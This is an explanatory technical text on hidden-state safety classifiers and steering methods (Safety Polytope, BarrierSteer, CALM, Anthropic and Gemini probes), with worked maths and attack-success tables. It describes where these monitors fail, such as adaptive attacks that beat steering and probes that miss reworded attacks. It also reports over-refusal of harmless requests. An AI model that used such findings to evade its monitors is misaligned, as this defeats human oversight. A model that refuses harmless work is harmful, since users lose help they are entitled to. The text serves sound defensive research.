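### Fitting a boundary to examples

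The examples can come from human annotators or from a language model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, generates synthetic training texts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. In an example from Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. A region drawn from these texts depends on both the rule and how well the texts cover it.

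The simplest way to learn a half-space is to train a linear probe, like the toxicity classifier of Cheng and Amo Alonso. With p = σ(w·h + b) as the probability that a hidden state h is unsafe, the training loss is −log p for an unsafe example and −log(1 − p) for a safe one. Each training step changes the direction by

w ← w + η(y − p)h,

where y is 1 for unsafe examples and 0 for safe ones, and η is a small step size. If an unsafe example currently has p = 0.3, the step adds 0.7ηh to w, which raises the score of that example and of others like it. A safe example with the same p subtracts 0.3ηh. Alain and Bengio introduced these probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what a network's layers contain. They noted that the training problem is convex, so the training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

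### How the Safety Polytope learns its facets

A polytope is harder to fit, because training must also assign each unsafe example to a facet that excludes it. One could instead compute the smallest convex region that contains all the safe examples, but the standard algorithm's running time grows as the number of examples to the power of half the dimension, which is the 2,048th power for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Chen, As and Krause, who developed the Safety Polytope in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, therefore treat the task as classification and adapt a 2014 method called the Convex Polytope Machine.

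The hidden state h first passes through a "concept encoder", a single layer that computes f = ReLU(Ah + c), where A and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output f has 16,384 numbers, and a penalty on large values pushes most of them to zero. A single direction in a hidden state often responds to several unrelated concepts, and each number in this longer, sparser vector is meant to respond to just one.

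The facets then act on f. Let sₖ = wₖ·f − τₖ be the score for facet k, which is positive when the example lies outside that facet. The loss for one example is

- Σₖ max(0, m + sₖ) if the example is safe,
- max(0, m − sⱼ) if it is unsafe, where j is the facet assigned to it.

A safe example has to be inside every facet by at least the margin m, but an unsafe one only has to be outside its own facet by m. With two facets and m = 1, a safe example with scores of −3 and −0.4 has a loss of 0.6, all from the second facet, where it is inside by only 0.4. An unsafe example with scores of −2 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.7 if it belongs to the second facet and 3 if it belongs to the first. Once an example clears the margin, its loss is zero and it no longer influences the boundary, except through the penalties on f and on the size of the wₖ. In their attack experiments, Chen, As and Krause set m to 60 for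 Llama2 7B, 30 for Qwen2 1.5B and 5 for Ministral 8B. Such different values suggest that scores are not comparable across models.

If each unsafe example were assigned to the facet j that it violates most, a facet that is slightly ahead early in training would attract most of the examples, and the other facets would learn nothing. To prevent this, the method measures how evenly the examples are spread across facets, using the entropy −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of unsafe examples assigned to facet k. While the entropy is below a target, the method picks a random unsafe example and a random facet that the example already violates, and moves the example to that facet if this raises the entropy.

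The entropy target for K facets is ½ log₂ K, half the maximum. Using √K facets equally is enough to reach it, or about seven out of 50. This may be one reason why Chen, As and Krause found that many facets stayed inactive throughout training.

The encoder also changes the geometry, because the safe region is a polytope in the space of f, while the language model continues from the hidden state h. Suppose h is a single number, f consists of ReLU(h) and ReLU(h − 1), and the only facet requires f₁ − 2f₂ ≤ 0.5. The permitted values of h are then those up to 0.5 and those from 1.5 upwards. The safe region is in two pieces even though it has only one flat facet in the space of f, and h = 1 is equally far from both pieces. The loss does not prevent this, so the guarantee of a unique nearest point in the space of f does not carry over to h.

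### What the facets respond to

Training uses only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". To test whether facets still specialise, Chen, As and Krause trained a polytope with 50 facets on BeaverTails. They measured the mutual information between each facet's violations and each of the 14 harm categories (how much knowing one reveals about the other), scaled so that the best facet for each category scores 1. Without the concept encoder, single facets responded to many categories, and one scored above 0.93 on eight of them. With the encoder, facets that scored high on one category less often scored high on others.

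They also masked words in texts about child abuse and recorded how much each facet's response changed. One facet reacted most to words about kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. This is decent evidence that the facets specialise, though it is weaker than it looks. The scale gives the best facet for every category a score of 1, so a category that no facet detects well looks the same as one that a facet detects almost perfectly. The masked-word examples also cover only a few of the 50 facets.

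The number of facets affects classification less than one might expect. The table shows test accuracy on BeaverTails for Llama2 7B. The polytope's figures for single categories use whichever number of facets did best. The plain neural network is about the same size as the polytope.

| Category | One facet | Polytope | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| Hate speech | 80.0% | 88.3% | 88.5% |
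| Animal abuse | 60.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Misinformation | 55.0% | 75.5% | 71.7% |
| All categories together | 81.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |

On all the data together, extra facets add only one percentage point. The gains in some categories are much larger, but unreliable training probably explains part of them. The one-facet result for animal abuse had a standard deviation of 18 points between runs, and on Qwen2 1.5B one facet reached 93.5 per cent in that category. Misinformation is difficult for every method, which makes sense because whether a claim is false often depends on facts outside the text.

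### Two planes per category

Uehara and colleagues train a separate set of facets for each harm category, using the category labels that Chen, As and Krause withheld. They also replace the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, which has a second layer that must rebuild the hidden state from the features. Its loss is

‖Dec(f) − h‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where Dec is the rebuilding layer and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the features. The first term stops the encoder from discarding information that the classifier happens not to need, and the second keeps most features at zero.

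After the autoencoder is trained, the program sorts the unsafe examples into clusters by their features. The centre of each cluster sets the starting direction of one facet, and the lowest score in the cluster sets that facet's limit, so every unsafe example starts on the forbidden side of its cluster's facet. Further training adjusts the encoder and the facets together.

With random starting directions on Qwen2 1.5B, the best number of facets ranged from 5 to 25 across categories. With the autoencoder, two facets were enough for 10 of the 14 categories on that model and for 12 of 14 on the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 9B, where accuracy in those 12 ranged from 94.9 to 99.0 per cent. Of the other two categories on Qwen3.5 9B, unethical behaviour needed three facets and sexual content had no result. Uehara and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that each type of harm has a simple, low-dimensional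 boundary once the features are right.

That may be so, but two was the smallest number the procedure could select. The clustering picks the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. That score is undefined for a single cluster, and the search with random directions also started at two. One facet might have worked just as well in some categories, as it did for drug abuse in the Safety Polytope.

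It is also unclear how much the autoencoder adds to accuracy on the larger model. When the starting directions came from clusters of the hidden states themselves, accuracy was nearly as high, between 92.2 and 98.4 per cent, although seven of the 13 categories with results did best with more than two facets. On the smaller model, two facets were sometimes less accurate. For child abuse they reached 83.3 per cent, against 93.1 per cent for five facets with random starts. On the base version of the 9B model, two facets again sufficed for 12 categories by this method, but accuracy was as low as 80.6 per cent.

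### Training a cone

Uehara and colleagues expected cones to fit better than flat facets where the unsafe examples cluster tightly around one direction. But when they trained the axis and angle together, the angle often went to 90°, which made the cone a half-space. If the axis starts in a poor direction, widening the cone is the quickest way to catch the unsafe examples it misses, but a very wide cone provides little information about which way to turn the axis.

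They broke this cycle with a three-phase schedule. In the best version, the angle stays at 80° for 18 passes through the data while the axis and the limit settle. The program then multiplies the angle by 0.7, trains the angle alone for one pass, and trains everything together for three more. On the base model, the worst result of a two-phase schedule was 53.5 per cent, for drug abuse, whereas the best three-phase result was at least 93 per cent in every category. On the instruction-tuned model, the best configuration averaged 96.7 per cent, with false alarms on 3.3 per cent of safe texts.

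By the end of that training, however, the angle had returned to 87.1°, so the most accurate cone was almost flat. Across the 12 categories with autoencoder results for both shapes, cones were more accurate in five, flat facets were more accurate in five, and two were tied. The largest gain from cones was in child abuse, where accuracy rose from 95.7 to 97.4 per cent. A single model for all the categories was also more accurate with cones, at 95.6 per cent compared with 94.0, but Uehara and colleagues attribute that gap to the flat facets' direction vectors having unequal lengths, which their cone code corrects. In the same comparison, a cone trained in one phase was slightly more accurate than the three-phase version. These differences are small, so a system that has to correct vectors should probably keep the flat facets and their convex safe region.

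All these accuracies come from test texts of the same kind as the training texts. Uehara and colleagues did not test attacks or steering, but they ran a small blocking trial with 482 prompts on Qwen2 1.5B. Adding the polytope as a filter raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4 to 84.1 per cent and lowered the share of helpful prompts that got through from 96.5 to 89.3 per cent.

### Why a better classifier can be worse at correction

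Chen, As and Krause compared their polytope with a plain neural network of the same size, trained as an ordinary classifier. On the hidden states of Llama2 7B, the network classified 97.3 per cent of test examples correctly and the polytope 91.2 per cent. But when they used each boundary to steer the model, about 5 per cent of attacks succeeded with the network's boundary and 0.3 per cent with the polytope's, averaged over nine types of attack.

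Suppose all the unsafe examples lie near (1, 1) and all the safe ones near (0, 0). A boundary that limits the first coordinate to 0.5 classifies every example correctly, and so does one that limits the second coordinate to 0.5. If only the first coordinate affects what the model writes next, the first boundary moves (1, 1) to (0.5, 1) and changes the text, while the second moves it to (1, 0.5) and leaves the text unchanged. A boundary can therefore classify well but fail as a correction if it limits a feature that tends to accompany harm without causing it.

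Chen, As and Krause credit the polytope's explicit geometry for its better defence. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the two methods were also trained with different losses, and only the polytope had a wide margin and a sparsity penalty. But the comparison does show that classification accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a steering region, so designers have to test the correction itself.

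### When every token gets the same label

Annotators usually label a whole answer, while a system that works during generation has to judge every token. For their attack experiments, Chen, As and Krause saved each token's hidden state at layer 20 and labeled all of these states unsafe if the answer was unsafe. In an answer such as "You can buy both bottles at any supermarket. Mix them in a bucket," the first sentence is harmless, yet all its tokens count as unsafe. If the same sentence opens a harmless answer elsewhere in the data, its tokens count as safe.

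*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's system, explains that when a harmful and a harmless exchange share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm throughout that opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. A steering system that used the resulting boundary would correct sentences that were already acceptable.

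Their remedy has two parts. They average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token cannot raise an alarm. They then weight the loss at each position t by

exp(zₜ/T) / Σ exp(zᵢ/T),

where zₜ is the averaged score and T is a constant, set to 1. The positions with the highest scores get nearly all the weight. Suppose a harmful exchange has scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. An unweighted average gives a loss of about 2.7, almost all of it because the probe correctly treats the opening as harmless. The weighted loss is about 0.06. If a harmless exchange has the same scores, the false alarm at the third position gets almost the full weight and the loss is about 3. The probe can therefore wait for evidence of harm, but it pays heavily for a false alarm. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, averaging and weighting each improved detection, and the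 combination worked best.

The labels on early tokens are partly right, however. After a dangerous question, the hidden state at "Sure, here is how" may already predict the harmful answer, and that could be a good point for a steering system to intervene. Labels for whole answers don't distinguish this state from that of a harmless opening, and labelling individual tokens by hand would take much more work.

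### When most texts are harmless

Researchers often test classifiers on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, but real traffic is almost entirely harmless. Suppose a classifier flags 97 per cent of harmful texts (its sensitivity) and passes 97 per cent of harmless ones (its specificity), and that one text in 1,000 is harmful.

| Out of 100,000 texts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
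| 100 harmful | 97 | 3 |
| 99,900 harmless | 2,997 | 96,903 |

Only 97 of the 3,094 alarms are correct, about 3 per cent. The best cone of Uehara and colleagues has a false alarm rate of 3.3 per cent, so about as few of its alarms would be correct if the same share of texts were harmful. Catching the three missed harmful texts would barely raise the proportion of correct alarms, but raising the specificity to 99.9 per cent would bring it to about half.

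Checking every token makes a false alarm more likely. If the false alarm rate were 0.1 per cent per token and errors were independent, a harmless reply of 300 tokens would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one alarm. The true figure would be lower because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, but a low rate per token still doesn't guarantee a low rate per reply.

False alarms are one reason to correct texts instead of blocking them. A harmless text just inside the forbidden region needs only a small correction, which might change a few words, whereas blocking it withholds the whole answer. This advantage exists only if small corrections in embedding space make small changes to the text.

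A designer can also account for how rare harm is when setting the limit. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose the limit that minimises a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. With these weights, the selected probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 12 per cent of the probe's alarms would be correct.

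### Systems that detect and block

The companies that use hidden-state classifiers in production use the forbidden region only for testing, not for correction. In Anthropic's system, a linear probe reads the hidden states from all the model's layers at every token. If its score exceeds a limit, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the exchange. A weighted average of the two scores, with 55 per cent of the weight on the probe, then determines whether the system refuses.

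Cunningham and colleagues ran this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the refusal rate was 0.05 per cent. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have produced about 110 times as many refusals. The second stage makes a fairly sensitive probe tolerable when nearly all traffic is harmless.

The probe adds little computation because it uses hidden states the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs 8 billion. Anthropic says the whole system increases computation by roughly 1 per cent. In about 1,700 hours of trying to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability but no single method that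 obtained detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

Kramár and colleagues also combine a probe with a language model, but they use two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and the language model decides the rest. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes can do very badly on unfamiliar text. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99.1 per cent of those in very long ones, because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. The probe they selected takes the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed only 3.0 per cent of attacks in very long prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts, but it missed 42.5 per cent of attacks that a language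 model had reworded.

These systems only need a boundary that puts most texts on the correct side, since a slower model can review the doubtful ones. Steering also requires the boundary to have the right orientation, and it applies the correction before the next word appears. Cunningham and colleagues leave using the classifier's signals during generation to future work.

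## Moving the model's internal state back into the safe region

A steering system corrects a model's hidden states while the model is writing. Suppose a user asks the household chatbot whether to combine the two cleaners, and the model has written "Yes, you can". A steering system chooses the next word as follows.

1. Run the model on the whole conversation up to a chosen layer, and take the last token's hidden state h.
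2. Test whether h lies in the safe region.
3. If it does not, replace h with a corrected state h′.
4. Run the remaining layers from h′ to get a probability for every possible next token.
5. Pick a token, append it to the text and start again.

The correction cannot remove "Yes, you can" once the model has written it, but it can still make the sentence continue with "poison yourself that way" instead of instructions. Steering systems differ mainly in step 3. The Safety Polytope changes the internal state at layer 20, so in Llama2 7B the remaining 12 of 32 layers process the changed state before the model produces the next token.

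### Fixed corrections

The simplest systems skip the test in step 2 and make the same kind of change at every token. Activation addition takes the average hidden state of safe answers, subtracts that of unsafe answers, and adds a multiple of the difference r to every state:

h′ = h + αr.

Directional ablation uses the same r but removes the part of h that runs along it:

h′ = h − (r·h/‖r‖²) r.

Suppose safe states average (0.2, 0.5) and unsafe ones (0.8, 0.5), so r = (−0.6, 0). With α = 1, addition moves the unsafe state (0.8, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.4), as intended, but it also moves the harmless state (0.2, 0.4) to (−0.4, 0.4), a kind of state the later layers may rarely have processed. Ablation moves both states to (0, 0.4), so the later layers can no longer distinguish them. Projection onto a half-space would leave the harmless state unchanged.

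Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BARRIERSTEER*, tested both methods on four models as baselines for their own system. They measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests that still obtain a harmful answer, averaged over nine kinds of attack. Addition barely changed the rate on Gemma 2 9B (19.5 to 19.0 per cent) or Ministral 8B (51.2 to 51.3 per cent), though they set α to 1, and a larger value might have had more effect. Ablation lowered the rate on Gemma to 13.6 per cent, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.2 to 49.5 per cent. Refusals also rose from 28.0 to 43.2 per cent on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

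CALM, which Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content*, developed, is a more careful form of ablation. It removes several directions at once from the output of the model's last layer. To find them, the method averages the token vectors of each answer in three collections: harmful answers to harmful prompts, harmless answers to the same prompts, and ordinary answers to everyday prompts. A matrix W then "whitens" the vectors, which means that it rescales and mixes their coordinates until all of them vary equally and no two are correlated. The method subtracts whatever lies along the average ordinary answer, so that general features of style do not drown out the difference between harm and refusal. It then extracts the K main directions of the harmful set and of the harmless set. A rotation Q lines these directions up with the coordinate axes, and a matrix P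 sets the K harmful coordinates to zero. Undoing the rotation and the whitening gives

x′ = W⁻¹Q⁻¹PQW(x − μ) + μ,

where μ is the average vector. Whitening helps because harmful and harmless features often occur together. After it, the coordinates that remain are uncorrelated with the ones that P removes. All the matrices are fixed in advance, so the correction adds little computation.

Belo and colleagues then used perplexity, which is lower for more probable text, to compare how probable prewritten safe and harmful answers were under the model. For the pretrained Llama 3 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse, the harmful answer was more probable in 77.9 per cent of cases. Removing 20 directions reduced this to 44.7 per cent, but also doubled the perplexity of the safe answers, from 5.3 to 10.6. For the instruction-tuned version, removing 20 directions raised the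 share of cases in which the harmful answer was more probable from 22.4 to 25.4 per cent, and the best setting, removing five, lowered it only to 20.1 per cent. These results suggest that a fixed correction helps most when a model has learned little about refusing, and adds little when the model already refuses fairly well.

### The Safety Polytope's search for a nearby state

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* makes the correction depend on the hidden state. The facets of its polytope act on the features f(h) of the hidden state. If h satisfies every facet, the model continues undisturbed. Otherwise, the ideal correction is the h′ that solves

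minimise ‖h′ − h‖₁ subject to wₖ·f(h′) ≤ τₖ for every facet k.

The measure ‖h′ − h‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in the individual numbers of the state. Ignoring the encoder, suppose a state exceeds the limit of a facet with w = (0.8, 0.6) by 0.4. Ordinary projection, which minimises ordinary distance, subtracts (0.32, 0.24), a total change of 0.56. Subtracting (0.5, 0) also removes the excess, with a total change of only 0.5, so it is the smaller correction by this measure. When the state has thousands of numbers, minimising this measure tends to change a few of them a lot.

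Because of the encoder, there is no formula for the solution. Chen, As and Krause approximate it by taking 100 small steps downhill on the loss

‖h′ − h‖₁ + λ₁ Σₖ min(0, vₖ) + λ₂ Σₖ max(0, vₖ),

where vₖ = wₖ·f(h′) − τₖ is positive for a facet that h′ violates. The term with λ₂ penalises violations, and the term with λ₁ rewards moving deeper inside the facets that h′ already satisfies. Replacing the hard constraint by a penalty means that the final state can still lie outside the region.

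The final state can also be much further inside the safe region than necessary. On Qwen2 1.5B, λ₂ was 10 and λ₁ was 5,000, so the loss rewarded depth inside the region 500 times as strongly as it penalised a violation. Steering on that model is closer to pushing the state towards the interior than to finding the nearest permitted point. On Ministral 8B, the values were 0.25 and 0, so the loss gave no reward for depth.

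The results look strong on two of the three models. They include one adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to the target model. Chen, As and Krause kept this attack out of the training data.

| Model | Nine attacks, no defence | Nine attacks, steering | Adaptive attack alone, no defence | Adaptive attack alone, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 60% | 2% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 100% | 14% |
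| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 100% | 100% |

The average attack success rate of 11.81 per cent on Qwen2 1.5B is mostly due to the adaptive attack, which always succeeded. The other eight attacks succeeded between 0.15 and 1.42 per cent of the time.

Under attack, the steered Ministral 8B often produced incoherent text. Incoherent answers count as successful defences in the attack success rate, so the figure of 3.25 per cent makes sensible refusals look more common than they were. The damage seems confined to attacked prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Ministral's accuracy was 63.4 per cent without steering and 63.3 per cent with it.

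A further experiment on the same model gives direct evidence that correcting can harm accuracy less than blocking. The system wrote "Sorry" instead of steering as soon as the polytope flagged a token. Accuracy on MMLU dropped to 28.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the polytope must have flagged a large share of harmless questions. Steering with the same polytope kept accuracy at 63.3 per cent, so its corrections rarely changed the answer. However, an MMLU answer is only a letter, so the experiment doesn't show how repeated false alarms affect a page of text.

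The direction of the correction matters a great deal. Without the encoder, seven attacks on Ministral still succeeded 51.5 per cent of the time on average, against 1.7 per cent with it. When Chen, As and Krause steered Ministral with the boundary of an ordinary neural network, one automated attack succeeded 74.3 per cent of the time, up from 48.3 per cent with no defence. A badly aimed correction can evidently make a model comply with a request it would otherwise have refused.

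### Control barrier functions

Tran and colleagues released BarrierSteer in February 2026 and revised it in May. It uses curved boundaries and replaces the 100 steps with a formula. Both the boundary and the correction come from a standard technique for controlling robots and vehicles.

A control barrier function b is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The technique allows a machine to move in any way that satisfies

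rate of change of b ≥ −αb,

where α is a positive constant. Suppose b is a car's distance from a wall in metres and α is 0.5 per second. At 10 metres the car may approach the wall at up to 5 metres per second, and at 1 metre only at 0.5. The distance can shrink exponentially but never reach zero. If the car has somehow got past the boundary, b is negative and the same condition forces it to return, faster the further out it is. For b to qualify as a control barrier function, every state must allow at least one control that satisfies the condition. (The general definition replaces αb by any increasing function of b that is zero at zero.)

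To apply this to text, Tran and colleagues treat the hidden state as a moving object that takes one step per token. Its velocity at step t is hₜ − hₜ₋₁, the difference between the last two tokens' states. Software can overwrite a hidden state with any vector, so the control is a new velocity u. The analogy with a car is loose, because a language model computes each new state from the whole text, not only from the previous state. The theorem behind the method assumes that this approximation is good enough for one step at a time.

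### Learning the barriers

Nobody can write down b for harmful text, so BarrierSteer learns it from examples. By default it uses four small neural networks b₁ to b₄, and a state counts as safe if all four give a value of at least zero. The loss for one example is

- Σₖ max(0, −bₖ(h)) if the example is safe,
- max(0, minₖ bₖ(h) + ε) if it is unsafe, where ε is a margin.

With two barriers and ε = 0.5, a safe example with values of 0.7 and −0.2 has a loss of 0.2 because the second barrier wrongly excludes it. An unsafe example with values of 0.7 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.6, all from the second barrier, which is closer than the first to excluding it. A constant sets the weight of unsafe examples relative to safe ones.

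This loss has the same structure as the Safety Polytope's with the signs reversed, except that it requires no margin for safe examples and always assigns each unsafe example to the barrier nearest to excluding it. It has no equivalent of the polytope's entropy rule to spread the examples out.

Most of the experiments used examples from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. Tran and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack for 320 of its requests and saved the state of every token at layer 20, about 2.75 million states per model. As with the polytope, they gave each state the label of the whole answer it came from. The four networks for Qwen2 1.5B have 23.6 million parameters in total, slightly fewer than the polytope's 25.7 million, so a larger safety component cannot explain a difference in results.

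### The correction

BarrierSteer acts only if at least one barrier is negative at the new state hₜ. It then looks for the velocity u that is closest to the original one, v = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, among those that satisfy the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − v‖² subject to ∇bₖ(hₜ)·u + αbₖ(hₜ) ≥ 0 for every k.

The gradient ∇bₖ points in the direction in which bₖ rises fastest, so ∇bₖ·u predicts how much the velocity u will change bₖ. Each condition is a half-space in the space of velocities, which makes this a quadratic program. With a single barrier b and gradient g = ∇b(hₜ), the solution is the projection formula again:

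u = v + max(0, −αb(hₜ) − g·v) g/‖g‖².

The corrected state is h′ = hₜ₋₁ + u, and the model continues from there.

For example, the barrier b(h) = 0.5 − h₁ requires the first number of the state to be at most 0.5. The previous state was (0.3, 0.2), the new state is (0.7, 0.4), and α is 0.01. The velocity is v = (0.4, 0.2), the gradient is g = (−1, 0), and b(hₜ) is −0.2. The condition becomes −u₁ − 0.002 ≥ 0, so u₁ can be at most −0.002, and the best velocity is (−0.002, 0.2).

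| State | Value | b |
|---|---|---|
| Previous | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| New, before correction | (0.7, 0.4) | −0.2 |
| Projection onto the safe region | (0.5, 0.4) | 0 |
| BarrierSteer, α = 0.01 | (0.298, 0.4) | 0.202 |
| BarrierSteer, α = 1 | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.4 |

Projection stops at the boundary. BarrierSteer cancels the whole movement towards the boundary and adds a small push back, so its correction is about twice as long in this example (0.402 instead of 0.2). The second number is free to change as before. (Elsewhere Tran and colleagues write the condition with the barrier's value at the previous state, which would give 0.302 instead of 0.298.)

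"Barrier method" is a slightly odd name for this, because BarrierSteer leaves a state alone until it has crossed the boundary. In a car, the same condition would apply the brakes well before the wall. A larger α makes the steering stronger because the correction happens outside the safe region, where a larger α requires a faster return. Inside the region, it would allow a faster approach to the boundary.

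The correction works less well when the previous state was already outside the safe region. If the state moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.4), the corrected state with α = 0.01 is (0.796, 0.4), whose first coordinate is still far above the limit of 0.5. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may not bring the state into the safe region. If each token reduced the violation by 1 per cent, halving it would take about 69 tokens.

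When the barrier function b is curved, a correction calculated to reach the safe region can miss it, because the gradient predicts b accurately only for small steps. The training loss constrains the values of b but not its gradient, even though the gradient determines the direction and length of every correction. Where b is nearly flat, dividing by the gradient's length makes the correction large.

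### Merging several barriers

With several barriers, a solver can handle the quadratic program directly, but this takes time at every token. BarrierSteer normally merges the barriers into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κbₖ(h)).

This "log-sum-exp" formula is a smooth version of the minimum. The lowest barrier contributes the largest term to the sum, and the constant κ determines how much larger that term is than the others. B is never higher than the lowest barrier, so a state with B ≥ 0 satisfies every constraint. The closed form for one barrier then applies to B.

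The smoothing makes the merged barrier B stricter than the originals. If two barriers have values of 0.2 and 0.3, B is almost exactly 0.2 with κ = 100 and about 0.17 with κ = 10. With κ = 1 it is −0.44, which is negative even though the state satisfies both rules comfortably. B is never higher than the average of the K barriers minus (ln K)/κ. With four barriers and κ = 100, the values in most of the experiments, this offset is only 0.014.

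### The two systems on unseen requests

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer and their rerun of the Safety Polytope on 80 harmful requests that appeared in neither system's training data. This table shows the adaptive attack in its own columns, separate from the nine standard attacks.

| Model | Standard attacks: no defence | Polytope | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | Polytope | BarrierSteer |
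|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.50% | 8.00% | 0.00% | 70.0% | 67.3% | 53.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.19% | 23.91% | 0.83% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama2 7B | 6.06% | 6.88% | 1.28% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.89% | 5.35% | 0.66% | 62.0% | 63.3% | 24.8% |

The polytope does far worse in the rerun than in its developers' tests. Without the adaptive attack, the average rate for Ministral in the original results fell from about 50 per cent with no defence to 1.7 per cent with steering. In the rerun, it fell from nearly the same level to 23.91 per cent. On Llama2 7B, steering cut the rate from 7.0 to 0.05 per cent in the original tests but gave no benefit in the rerun.

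The stricter test probably explains much of the gap. In the original experiments, Chen, As and Krause split the training and test data by attack prompt, so the same request could appear in both sets in different prompts. A boundary fitted partly to particular requests would do well on that test but badly on new requests.

But the rerun was not an exact copy. Tran and colleagues used λ₁ = 0.0001 for every model, which removes the strong inward push that the original used on Qwen2 1.5B. Their default for λ₂ was 2, whereas the original values ranged from 0.25 to 10. They also divided the distance term by the number of entries in the hidden state, so the weights are not directly comparable. Varying λ₂ between 1 and 20 made almost no difference, but they report this check only for Gemma, a model that was not in the original paper. The rerun is useful evidence, but it comes from the developers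 of a competing system and does not show how well a carefully tuned polytope would handle unseen requests.

Tran and colleagues say they used α = 0.01 throughout BarrierSteer, but their fuller results show that the table's rows for Gemma, Ministral and Llama2 come from α = 0.1. With α = 0.01, standard attacks on Ministral succeeded 8.57 per cent of the time and the adaptive attack 61.33 per cent. On Gemma, the adaptive attack succeeded slightly more often at that setting than with no defence (73 per cent), and it succeeded more than half the time at every setting they tried. The 53 per cent in the table had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs.

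The same automatic classifier labelled the training answers and judged the test answers. If it consistently mislabels some kinds of answers, the barriers can reproduce those errors, and the test will not reveal them. As with the polytope, a low attack success rate does not show whether the model refused clearly or produced nonsense.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest has nine billion parameters. Tran and colleagues leave frontier models to future work. Anthropic and Google run hidden-state classifiers on much larger models, but these classifiers detect harm and do not steer. We can therefore infer little from their success about whether steering works at that size.

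### Why BarrierSteer's network boundaries work better

Chen, As and Krause found that a neural network made a poor steering boundary, yet BarrierSteer uses neural networks and outperforms their polytope. The two methods train and use their networks differently. Chen, As and Krause trained an ordinary classifier and steered with it using the same 100-step search as for the polytope. BarrierSteer trains its networks with a margin for unsafe examples and steers by cancelling the state's last movement along the gradient.

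Two experiments suggest that the boundary and the correction both matter. In the first, Tran and colleagues used BarrierSteer's trained barriers on Gemma to detect when to intervene, but replaced its correction with one of the fixed corrections. Standard attacks then succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time with activation addition and 12.5 per cent with directional ablation, compared with 0 per cent with BarrierSteer's own correction.

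The other experiment replaced the networks with linear probes, which have flat boundaries. It used Qwen2 1.5B and WildGuardMix, a dataset with 14 categories of risk, and trained one barrier per category. When the quadratic program was solved for all 14 barriers, 1.82 per cent of answers were harmful with networks and 8.87 per cent with linear probes, compared with 22.77 per cent for the unsteered model. Curved boundaries evidently help, though flat ones achieved about two thirds of the same reduction.

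### The price of stronger steering

An operator can change the constant α without retraining to choose between stronger protection and fewer side effects. These are the results on Qwen2 1.5B, in per cent.

| α | Standard attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
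| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

Standard attacks almost never succeed, even at α = 0.001, where the push back into the safe region is negligible. Cancelling the movement across the boundary is apparently enough to stop them. Only the adaptive attack requires a strong push, and at the settings that stop it, the model refuses about three-quarters of harmless requests.

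At the settings in the main comparison, over-refusal rises only slightly, from 28.0 to 32.0 per cent on Gemma, from 41.6 to 43.4 on Llama2, and from 20.4 to 21.0 on Ministral. But raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 on Ministral increases refusals of harmless requests from 21 to 68 per cent and lowers the GSM8K score from 62.6 to 10.3. Results at the higher setting also varied widely between runs, so an operator would have to test each newly trained set of barriers before choosing α.

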